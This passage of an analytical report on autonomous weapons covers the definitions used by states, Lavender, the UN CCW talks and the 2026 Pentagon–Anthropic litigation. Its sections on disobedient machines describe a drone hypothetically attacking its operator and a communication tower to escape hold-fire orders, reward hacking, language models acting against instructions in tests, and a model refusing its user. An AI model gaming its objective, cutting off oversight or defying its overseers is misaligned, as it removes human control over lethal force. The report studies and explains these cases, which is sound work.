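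The officers' anonymity is a weakness. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. But six people with first-hand experience are better evidence than one, and later reporting is consistent with part of what they said. Some of the more than a dozen people interviewed for an NZ Herald article said automation had made it easier to produce large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. This supports the claim about speed but not the 20-second figure.

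### Why no definition covers Lavender

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under any definition that governments use, even if everything the officers said is true. An officer approved each name, which excludes Lavender from the American and Chinese definitions. People set its criteria, so it doesn't meet the French committee's test either. Lavender has no warhead, and pilots flew the aircraft that dropped the bombs.

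Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition comes closest, because it includes robots whose human supervision is too limited to matter. But it describes a robot that uses force, and a list of names doesn't use force.

If an army connected the same list to a drone that searched for and attacked each person on it, the two together would be an autonomous weapon. If the army then added an officer who pressed a button for each name after 20 seconds, the drone would become semi-autonomous, although the same people would probably die. The definitions depend on whether somebody approved the target, regardless of how much that person knew or whether he or she ever refused one.

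So a Harpy, which attacks radars, counts as autonomous, while software that helps choose thousands of people to kill doesn't. This is the best recent evidence for the neglect objection, but it also suggests the objection is too narrow when it mentions only weapons.

Widening the definition would be a poor solution. If software that proposes targets counted as a weapon, a shared map or an intelligence database might too, and armies need both to avoid hitting the wrong building. The demand for meaningful human control addresses the problem more directly, because it concerns the officer's information, time and power to decide. An officer with 20 seconds and no duty to look at the underlying intelligence would not have that control, whether a drone or a piloted jet dropped the bomb. But states have mostly discussed the demand in talks about autonomous weapons, where a government can say that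 its software doesn't count as an autonomous weapon.

### Whether automating tasks makes a weapon autonomous

Borsari objects to much of the alarm about these systems. He argues in his article for CEPA that onboard vision and similar software speed up particular tasks for tired or overloaded operators but "do not make a weapons system fully autonomous by default". Terminal guidance supports his argument, because a pilot still chooses the target even when the drone can navigate, follow a truck and steer into it without help.

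If the software's tasks include choosing the target and attacking it, though, the weapon is autonomous in the functional sense. Borsari agrees that the Harpy engages radars without human supervision, but he doesn't count it as fully autonomous, because a person sets its area and frequency range and it can't learn or change its rules. For him, a fully autonomous weapon is one that teaches itself, and he found no evidence that any army had used one.

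That still seems to be true. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the drone in Zaporizhzhia as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Nobody has reported that it kept learning during the flight.

Borsari uses learning as his dividing line because he thinks weapons that don't learn are predictable. That holds for the Harpy, which homes in on radar, but not for a drone that recognises things by sight. Such a drone may give the same answer every time it sees the same picture, but nobody can list in advance all the pictures it will get wrong. Kallenborn mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel was enough to mislead a vision system. He also noted that a child walking down a street won't be carrying a powerful radar, but software might mistake the child for a soldier.

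Borsari also expected armies to limit autonomous targeting mostly to cases where military targets are easy to tell from civilian ones and bystanders are at little risk. He wrote this before the tests in Zaporizhzhia, and if the Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia has already gone beyond those limits.

| Case | Who chose the target | Autonomous in the functional sense? | Could anyone stop it? | Evidence |
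| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Only if it attacked without an operator | Unknown | A UN passage about what it could do; the maker's denial |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | No | Not once the link fails | Strong: officials, pilots and researchers |
| Hornet, 2026 | Pilots in at least some attacks | Yes, if nobody confirms the target | Unclear | A reference work and one defence source |
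| "Terminator mode" test, 2024 | The drone | Yes | No | One manufacturer |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Russians chose the station, the drone an object in it | Yes for the Red Cross, arguable for the Pentagon | No | Recovered computers, examined by Ukraine |
| Lavender | Officers, from the software's list | No | Yes | Unnamed officers, whom the military contradicts |

The "Terminator" drones and the one in Zaporizhzhia also fit another meaning of full autonomy, a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started. An ordinary drone with terminal guidance fits it too after its link fails. In none of the six cases did a machine set its own goals. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, even the drones at Chasiv Yar were doing what their users had sent them to do.

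## Whether machines that disobey orders are still speculation

The guns and drones described so far do what someone programmed them to do, even unsupervised. Critics of the debate complain about speculation over robots that refuse orders or turn on the people who give them. Whether such robots are still speculation depends on the kind of disobedience. "Insubordination" covers several kinds with different causes, and some kinds are already common.

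### Five reasons an order might fail

Suppose a ship's crew gives its gun an order and the gun doesn't carry it out. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What it requires | Has anyone observed it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious rebellion | Awareness, and motives of the machine's own | Only in fiction |
| Malfunction | A faulty part or false data | Yes, in weapons |
| Badly specified goal | A goal that differs from what commanders want, and software good enough to pursue it | Yes, in software trained on games |
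| Acting against instructions | The ability to process an instruction and then do something else | Yes, in tests of general-purpose AI models |
| Trained refusal | A maker who builds limits into the machine | Yes, in everyday use |

In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" to English, artificial workers consciously rebel against their makers and wipe out humanity. Nobody has shown that any machine has the awareness or grievances such a rebellion would require, and all known weapon accidents can be explained without them.

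Weapons have always malfunctioned. In April 2003, radar interference caused a false missile to appear on a Patriot crew's screen, which led to the death of an American pilot. The system treated the false data as real and operated according to its settings, so it did not disobey anyone.

The Patriot's shooting down of a British Tornado eleven days earlier is harder to classify. The computer was working and correctly applied its criteria, but those criteria were too broad, which makes this a simple specification error.

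The problem gets worse when software can search for its own ways of reaching a goal, because it may find ones that nobody thought to rule out. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

### The drone that attacked its operator

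The best-known story of a disobedient weapon comes from a May 2023 talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of the talk, part of which Willison (2023) reposted, described a simulated test in which an AI drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. Because training had "reinforced" destroying the sites as the preferred option, the drone treated the human's no-go decisions as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

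Hamilton's explanation, quoted by DroneXL (2023), was that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". In his story, the drone then learned that it would lose points for killing the operator. According to Gizmodo Australia, he said it started destroying the communication tower instead, so that the operator could no longer stop it.

None of this happened. An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". The society then corrected its summary to say that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction, in which Hamilton still defended the point of the story. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, because anyone could see that the outcome was plausible.

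The drone, the training and the attack were therefore fiction, but the problem with the goal is real. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for obeying orders, and the operator forbids attacks on three of the ten sites.

1. If the drone obeys, it scores 70.
2. If it kills the operator first, it can destroy all ten sites and score 100.
3. The engineers now subtract 50 points for killing the operator. That brings the score for doing so down to 50, which is worse than obeying.
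4. If the drone destroys the tower, it receives no more orders to hold fire. It scores 100 again, because the engineers set no penalty for this.

Software that maximises its score would attack the tower, even with no dislike of the operator and no idea of what death is. The engineers could add a penalty for attacking the tower, but they would then have to think of every other way the software could avoid receiving an order, such as flying out of radio range.

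Awarding points only for sites the operator has approved would be better, because the drone would then gain nothing by cutting itself off. But a capable enough system could still score more by making a harmless site look dangerous to the operator.

The drone in Hamilton's story would also need some internal model of the operator, including where the operator is and how the tower affects the drone's orders, and it would have to be able to aim at something other than a missile site. A Harpy has none of this, since it only homes in on radar signals. A program that learns by trial and error would normally have to attack the operator in simulation before it learned that doing so raised its score, which would give its engineers a chance to notice. The outcome is plausible for a careless training exercise, but much less so for a weapon that an air force has tested properly.

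Destroying the tower in Hamilton's story only helps the drone if it can carry on without a signal, and Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance are designed to do this. They pose little risk of the problem in the story, since a pilot has already chosen the target. But if armies also let weapons with broader goals carry on without a signal, they lose the simple safeguard of a weapon stopping when it loses contact with its operator.

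### AI models that act against instructions

A badly specified goal can cause trouble even in a program that has no notion of an order, but language models take orders in ordinary words and usually follow them. In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that general-purpose AI models sometimes acted against clear instructions. Many of the tests used artificial situations, and some aimed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often this happens in normal use. But they show that a machine can act against an instruction when nothing is broken, so this kind of disobedience is no longer speculation.

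Language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and the risk is greater when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists both points among the undisputed facts in a lawsuit this year between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

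Engineers shape a model with examples and rewards instead of written rules, so it can pick up habits that they didn't intend and can't easily find. People disagree about whether a model that ignores an instruction "intends" anything, but that question matters less to a commander than whether the model follows the order.

These findings don't apply directly to the software in most weapons. Neither the Phalanx nor the drone in Zaporizhzhia can take in an instruction in words, let alone act against it. If such a drone hits a bus, that is a mistake rather than disobedience. Its software may be faulty or badly specified, but tests of language models provide very little evidence about that.

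That would change if an army put a general-purpose model in command of weapons. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the same dispute, describes how an army could deploy Claude so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches the strike.

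A model in that position could go wrong in many more ways than a gun. Commanders would give it orders in ordinary language, which always leaves gaps for the model to fill. It could divide a mission into steps and use other software to carry them out, so it might take a step that nobody had thought to forbid. If it directed a whole group of drones, one misjudgement could affect all of them. Engineers can test a gun against most of the objects it is likely to encounter at sea, but they can't test a model against every order a commander might give. Some weapons might then fit France's category of weapons that change their own rules, which had no members in 2021.

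Even rare disobedience would matter at the scale of current wars. Ukraine reportedly made about 10,000 attacks with Hornets in three months. If a model directed that many attacks and disobeyed its instructions in one out of every thousand, it would carry out about ten attacks against orders. That rate is hypothetical, because nobody has published an actual one for this kind of task. An army would need to know the actual rate before giving a model the job.

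A model wouldn't need to be superintelligent to ignore an order, or even cleverer than its commander. Armies can reduce the danger by keeping the final permission to fire outside the model. A person could hold it, or a simple device could cut power to the launchers outside a set area. The narrowness of older software is an advantage here, because a device that only checks a position can't reinterpret its instructions. A person who approves one of the model's proposals every 20 seconds would be a much weaker safeguard, as the officers' accounts of Lavender suggest.

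### A model that might refuse the military

In all these cases, neither the maker nor the user wants the machine to disobey. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, is about a model that might refuse its user because its maker trained it to.

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests every day, and in 2025 Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A model that refuses in this way disobeys its user but does what its maker trained it to do, so whether it is insubordinate depends on whether the user's or the maker's orders take priority.

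American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the California court, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two.

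Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the limits reflected how the models behave and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic's reasons weren't purely technical, since it also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

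Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. After the company refused his terms, he publicly accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this accusation from the appeals ruling.

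There is a serious argument behind the accusation. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeals case, the institute's Joel Thayer said a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a software company, generals answer to an elected government. A refusal during a battle could also get soldiers killed.

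On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The justification came mostly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who is in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

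He also pointed to an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company had no objection to that use.

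The Pentagon's case ran together three kinds of influence that a supplier might have:

- **Contract.** Anthropic could forbid a use on paper, but it couldn't see what the military did with Claude or enforce the ban technically.
- **Remote control.** Anthropic said it had no way to access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.
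- **Training.** Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions to keep its systems up to date.

Only training could produce a machine that refuses an order by itself. The restriction on autonomous warfare that started the dispute was contractual, and Anthropic could object without Claude refusing anything.

### What the courts decided

The two laws led to two cases, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

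Lin also noted that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why these tests would miss a hidden problem. Michael's email to Amodei the day after Hegseth's formal decision is odd if the Pentagon suspected sabotage. Writing about a possible contract, Michael said, "I think we are very close here."

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as meaning only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully. Under that reading no bad motive is necessary, so the question for the majority was what Anthropic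 does to Claude.

The majority relied on training, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". It accepted that the disagreement over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the judges answered that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would have to accept new versions that Anthropic had trained.

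Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert products by deception, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, so their rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But Lin thought the government was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

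Both rulings still stood in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Axios expected in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would appeal against Lin's ruling.

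The appeals court was right that a company that trains a model has a lasting influence over what it does. The evidence that Claude would refuse a military order is much weaker, because the refusals at the public health agency came from the commercial version, while the Pentagon uses models built for national security work. The court's reasoning also applies to every supplier, since they all train their models. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a rival, the rival's developer would have the same kind of influence. The Pentagon could train a model itself, but that model might still act against instructions.

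Both sides also relied on the same weakness in the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was explaining why the Pentagon might reasonably want to get rid of it. Anthropic could have given the same reason why Claude should not choose targets unsupervised.

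Refusing an order can be right, and soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal ones. A model trained never to attack a hospital might supply a little of the restraint that Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to lack. The Pentagon could accept this in principle, since it asked only for lawful uses. But the model would have to distinguish lawful orders from illegal ones, and it would refuse any lawful order it misclassified.

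## Whether science fiction has diverted the public and the treaty talks

The speculation objection and the neglect objection both assume that attention to imagined machines reduces attention to real ones. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe the past decade without the *Terminator* films, but some evidence could still support it. Films would have diverted the public if thinking about robots made people worry less about weapons already in use. They would have diverted the treaty talks if they kept diplomats from making a rule for existing weapons.

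A newspaper article that illustrates the UN talks with a picture of a Terminator is not evidence that science fiction has diverted the public or the talks. There also wasn't much attention to divert from the systems already in use. When Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in 2012, the Phalanx had been in service for about 30 years, and governments had not yet begun talks on autonomous weapons. The campaign against "killer robots" helped to start those talks, and *Losing Humanity* discussed the Phalanx.

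### Films and opinion in the United States

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who found that both camps lacked facts, has studied public opinion several times. Her openDemocracy article *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. She also checked whether the slogan had frightened respondents. On Duck of Minerva, she wrote that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The slogan did seem to affect media coverage.

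Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts, later ran a survey experiment on films. They published it in 2018 and summarised it on the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half answered it afterwards, so the first half already had films on their minds when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots". They found that:

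- The name "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to the weapons.
- Reminding people of the films first made no significant difference across the whole sample.
- People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first. This was true only of the most devoted fans.

When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and others gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' opposition comes more from legitimate fears about the weapons than from campaigners' language.

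The first two results are good evidence against the charge that campaigners frightened people with a name. They don't rule out a small effect, because with about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. The result for devoted fans is harder to interpret, because people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ from everyone else in other ways.

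The experiment also can't measure the effect of a lifetime of films. Most Americans already knew about the Terminator, so a few questions about films may have added little. People may also not know where their fears come from. The claim of distraction is about which weapons people have in mind, but the experiment measured how many people objected. Someone can strongly oppose autonomous weapons while thinking only of humanoid robots, or only of the Phalanx.

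Other evidence suggests that opinion depends more on military need than on what the weapons are called. A researcher who replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) agreed that the public opposed autonomous weapons in principle, but found that support rose when he presented them as more necessary. The public's opposition therefore doesn't seem to come simply from fear of robots in films.

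Jeangène Vilmer was right to object when PAX dropped the word "totally" from a poll result, because someone who dislikes a totally autonomous robot may have nothing against a ship's gun with a crew watching it. But the example counts against the claim that science fiction has distracted people, because the omission made the result seem to apply to weapons already in use.

### A survey in India

In a January 2023 YouGov survey, Bode and Shimona Mohan, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, directly asked 510 adults in India whether fiction had influenced them. They published the results in a 2025 book edited by Bareis and Bächle.

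Bode and Mohan described four kinds of story about AI weapons. In the most familiar kind, which 395 of the 510 people knew, AI gives its makers more capable weapons for attack and defence. The others were about machines that overthrow their creators, machines that serve as companions or guardians, and machines that raise doubts about what it means to be human. When asked which kind had influenced people's thinking most, 35 per cent chose the more capable weapons and 25 per cent chose the uprising. Only 5 per cent said none had.

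Many people named Indian films instead of Hollywood ones. In *Robot* (2010), a scientist builds a humanoid for the Indian army, a rival gives it a malicious chip, and it makes an army of copies of itself. Other surveys suggest such stories haven't turned Indians against autonomous weapons. India was the most favourable country in Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with 50 per cent in support in 2018 and 56 per cent in 2020. Bode and Mohan suggest that India's border conflicts may partly explain why some people see AI weapons as useful. Films could still have reduced support, but they clearly haven't determined it.

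Fifty-seven per cent of respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons, 23 per cent said it hadn't and the rest were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, half the sample said they didn't know. Another 15 per cent gave invalid answers, including text copied from websites and some that seemed to come from AI. Most of those who wanted regulation didn't mention popular culture in their explanations. Bode and Mohan therefore decline to draw a firm conclusion about its influence. The questionnaire was also in English, which leaves out most Indians.

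One result does fit the neglect objection. Bode and Mohan thought the answers showed limited knowledge of AI weapons, and perhaps of how far armed forces already use AI. But people can be ignorant of air-defence systems for reasons unrelated to films. To show that fiction was responsible, a study would have to find that people who watched more of it knew less about existing weapons, or paid less attention when they read about them. Neither survey tested this. Bode et al. (2024) note in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers have paid little attention to stories about AI weapons in particular.

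### Fiction inside the campaign and the armed forces

A survey of the public can't show whether fiction influenced the campaigners and officials who set the agenda. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed campaigners at length and attended their main events. She was interested in whether stories change anyone's vote, and also in how they shape what people in politics find thinkable or worth saying.

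Carpenter wrote in a blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, that most of the science-fiction language came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign groups. She also suggested that jokes about science fiction can make a heated debate friendlier and give people who disagree a sense of belonging to the same group. This helps explain why a delegate might mention the Terminator during a break and then go back to working on the wording of a legal clause. The campaigners still bear some responsibility, since they chose a name that invited science-fiction images.

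Bareis and Bächle doubt that anyone can cleanly separate fact from fiction in this field. Much of the work on these weapons is secret, and the definitions can cover very different machines, so people fill the gaps with imagination. Governments then invest money and write policies with these imagined weapons in mind. Some armed forces also use invented futures to test their plans, and sailors nicknamed the Phalanx "R2-D2" because it looks like the robot in *Star Wars*.

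Their most useful example is a position paper from the treaty talks. In it, the German delegation told the CCW in 2018 that the ability to "learn and develop self-awareness" was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. Here a government, rather than a campaigner, introduced the science-fiction idea. Like Britain's old definition, Germany's criterion excluded every weapon that existed.

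People can still tell fact from fiction. They can inspect a Harpy, for example, to find out whether it can find and attack a radar by itself. Bareis and Bächle are more convincing about policy, where a government may base a real decision on an imagined weapon. In such a case, better reporting wouldn't be enough to remove the fiction, because the policy itself would have to change.

They also claim, in an argument different from either objection, that talk of intelligent weapons takes attention from "stupid" ones, meaning rifles, pistols and cheap mass-produced drones. They point out that guns killed 48,830 people in the United States in 2021. That total includes suicides, and few of the deaths had anything to do with war. Guns do far more harm than autonomous weapons, but diplomats in Geneva probably would not have dealt with American handguns even if they had not been discussing autonomous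 weapons.

### From "fully autonomous" to human control

Campaigners began in 2013 by asking for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The first CCW mandate left out "fully". It asked an informal meeting to discuss "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase "emerging technologies" is still in the official title of the talks. It has nothing to do with science fiction, but it makes it easier to treat a gun from 1980 as outside the scope of the talks.

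The group of governmental experts took over from the informal meetings, and India chaired its first sessions in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the group produced 11 guiding principles, which Bode and Mohan describe as its only substantive result by the time they wrote.

By then, the argument was moving away from the nature of the machine and towards what people must do. A weapon's intelligence is hard to measure, and experts had agreed that autonomy is a spectrum. If the rule is about human control, nobody has to decide where on that spectrum autonomy becomes "full". But agreement was still not easy. After one session, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that the two countries had objected to describing human control as a critical issue.

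In December 2021 the experts failed to agree on any recommendations, after months of work on an ambitious draft. Acheson (2021), in *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction*, blamed states that were developing the weapons and the "tyranny of consensus". States then gave the experts a new mandate, which the United Nations (2022) recorded, and replaced it two years later with one that appears in a report by the United Nations (2025). Along with the mandate from November 2026, they show how slowly the task has grown:

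| Year of decision | What states asked the experts to do |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Over five years, the experts' mandates have moved from possible measures to parts of an instrument, and then to the instrument itself. None of the three mandates commits states to a treaty, because "instrument" can also mean a document with no legal force.

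Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024 to 2026, organised them around a draft that he kept revising. In September 2025, delegates were still debating how to define the weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). They also debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. At the same session, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

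### The UN's working definition

By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

This is a functional definition. It doesn't mention full autonomy, learning or self-awareness, and a weapon that its crew can switch off may still meet it. It leaves out Germany's condition from 2018 and China's conditions about learning and being impossible to stop.

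Three notes follow the definition. The first allows a weapon to count as autonomous even if a person sets "the parameters of the target(s)". This answers the argument that people control every weapon because they programmed it. The second includes weapons that can be used only to injure people or damage objects, despite the word "lethal". The third allows for changes, including the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

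Several of the weapons described earlier would meet this definition:

- The Harpy would count, because it finds and attacks radars by itself.
- The Phalanx would count too, since it is able to do all three tasks in automatic mode. The crew's power to stop it doesn't change what it can do.
- The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would count if the Ukrainian experts are right about its code. By choosing the station, the Russians set the parameters but left the final choice of object to the drone.
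- A drone with terminal guidance would not count if its pilot has already selected the truck.

So the definition includes existing weapons, which is strong evidence that talk of robots did not keep them out of the negotiations. These weapons could still be exempted under the note about exclusions. A navy that wanted to protect its air defences could ask for an exception, and might well get one.

The rules in the December text also cover present and future weapons. They would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. Under the text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and states should provide it by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time and that it can't significantly change its mission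 parameters by itself.

The limits on area and duration matter for a Harpy today, while the limit on a weapon changing its mission is mostly about future machines like the French SALA. Both kinds of limit are in the same list, so the experts evidently didn't have to choose between current and future weapons. But most of the measures are things states "should" do, and many of the prohibitions repeat what the laws of war already forbid.

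### Software that proposes targets

The working definition doesn't cover decision-support systems like Lavender when a person approves each target, because that person is intervening in the selection. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" might cover targeting software that an army connected directly to a drone, if nobody had to approve each target.

The December text does include a measure for states to reduce *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. That is the worry about an officer approving names from a list, but the measure wouldn't cover that officer because it applies only to lethal autonomous weapon systems.

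This gap supports the neglect objection, but it isn't clear that science fiction caused it. The CCW restricts particular kinds of weapon, and a database isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. States have discussed military AI more broadly in a separate series of conferences that began in the Netherlands in 2023. The first meeting ended in a call for responsible use, which India did not sign, and the conferences have produced no binding limits.

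### From the September report to the November conference

The experts had to finish their work in 2026. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to preserve the draft's definition, which it called "workable and principled", and warned against narrowing it. By then, over 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

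The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, the chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Italy's disarmament mission (2026) announced that all 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements for defining the weapons and their use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), however, called the report "significantly watered down".

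Agreement on the wording also hid disagreement about its effect. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, Turkey could accept a text about human control without taking on new obligations. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

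The member states met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and a state that is open to negotiations hasn't promised to accept the result. The campaign's August list also included some states outside the CCW, so 98 of the CCW's 128 members were not necessarily in favour. Even allowing for this, many governments support an instrument or are open to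 negotiating one.

The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough and raised procedural objections. Løvold's account of the last two days shows what the opponents objected to:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, the usual mark for words without agreement. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate".
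2. On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the promise of a protocol, and offered to negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two on Saturday morning, they offered to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia still refused.
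5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called this a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. The new mandate is a step forward, as Thöni said, because no earlier one asked for a whole instrument, but any member can still block the instrument at the end of 2028.

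### Why the talks have been so slow

Four explanations are common: speculation about future machines, disputes over definitions, the consensus rule, and the military interests of states that have or want autonomous weapons.

Speculation probably did some harm in the early years. In 2018, Bode heard delegates discuss autonomous weapons as a matter for the future, and Germany insisted that a weapon must be self-aware to count as autonomous. But speculation no longer seems to be the main obstacle, since the talks did not speed up once the experts had a definition that covered existing weapons. The experts agreed on a text that did not mention superintelligence or a robot uprising, and the November conference still broke down over the word "negotiate".

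The charge of science fiction has also been a reason for delay, because a government that didn't want rules could use it to argue that there was no hurry. In 2017 Russia's ambassador dismissed *Slaughterbots* as something nobody need worry about for 25 or 30 years. Less than nine years later, according to Ukrainian investigators, a Russian drone that chose its own target killed three people at a petrol station.

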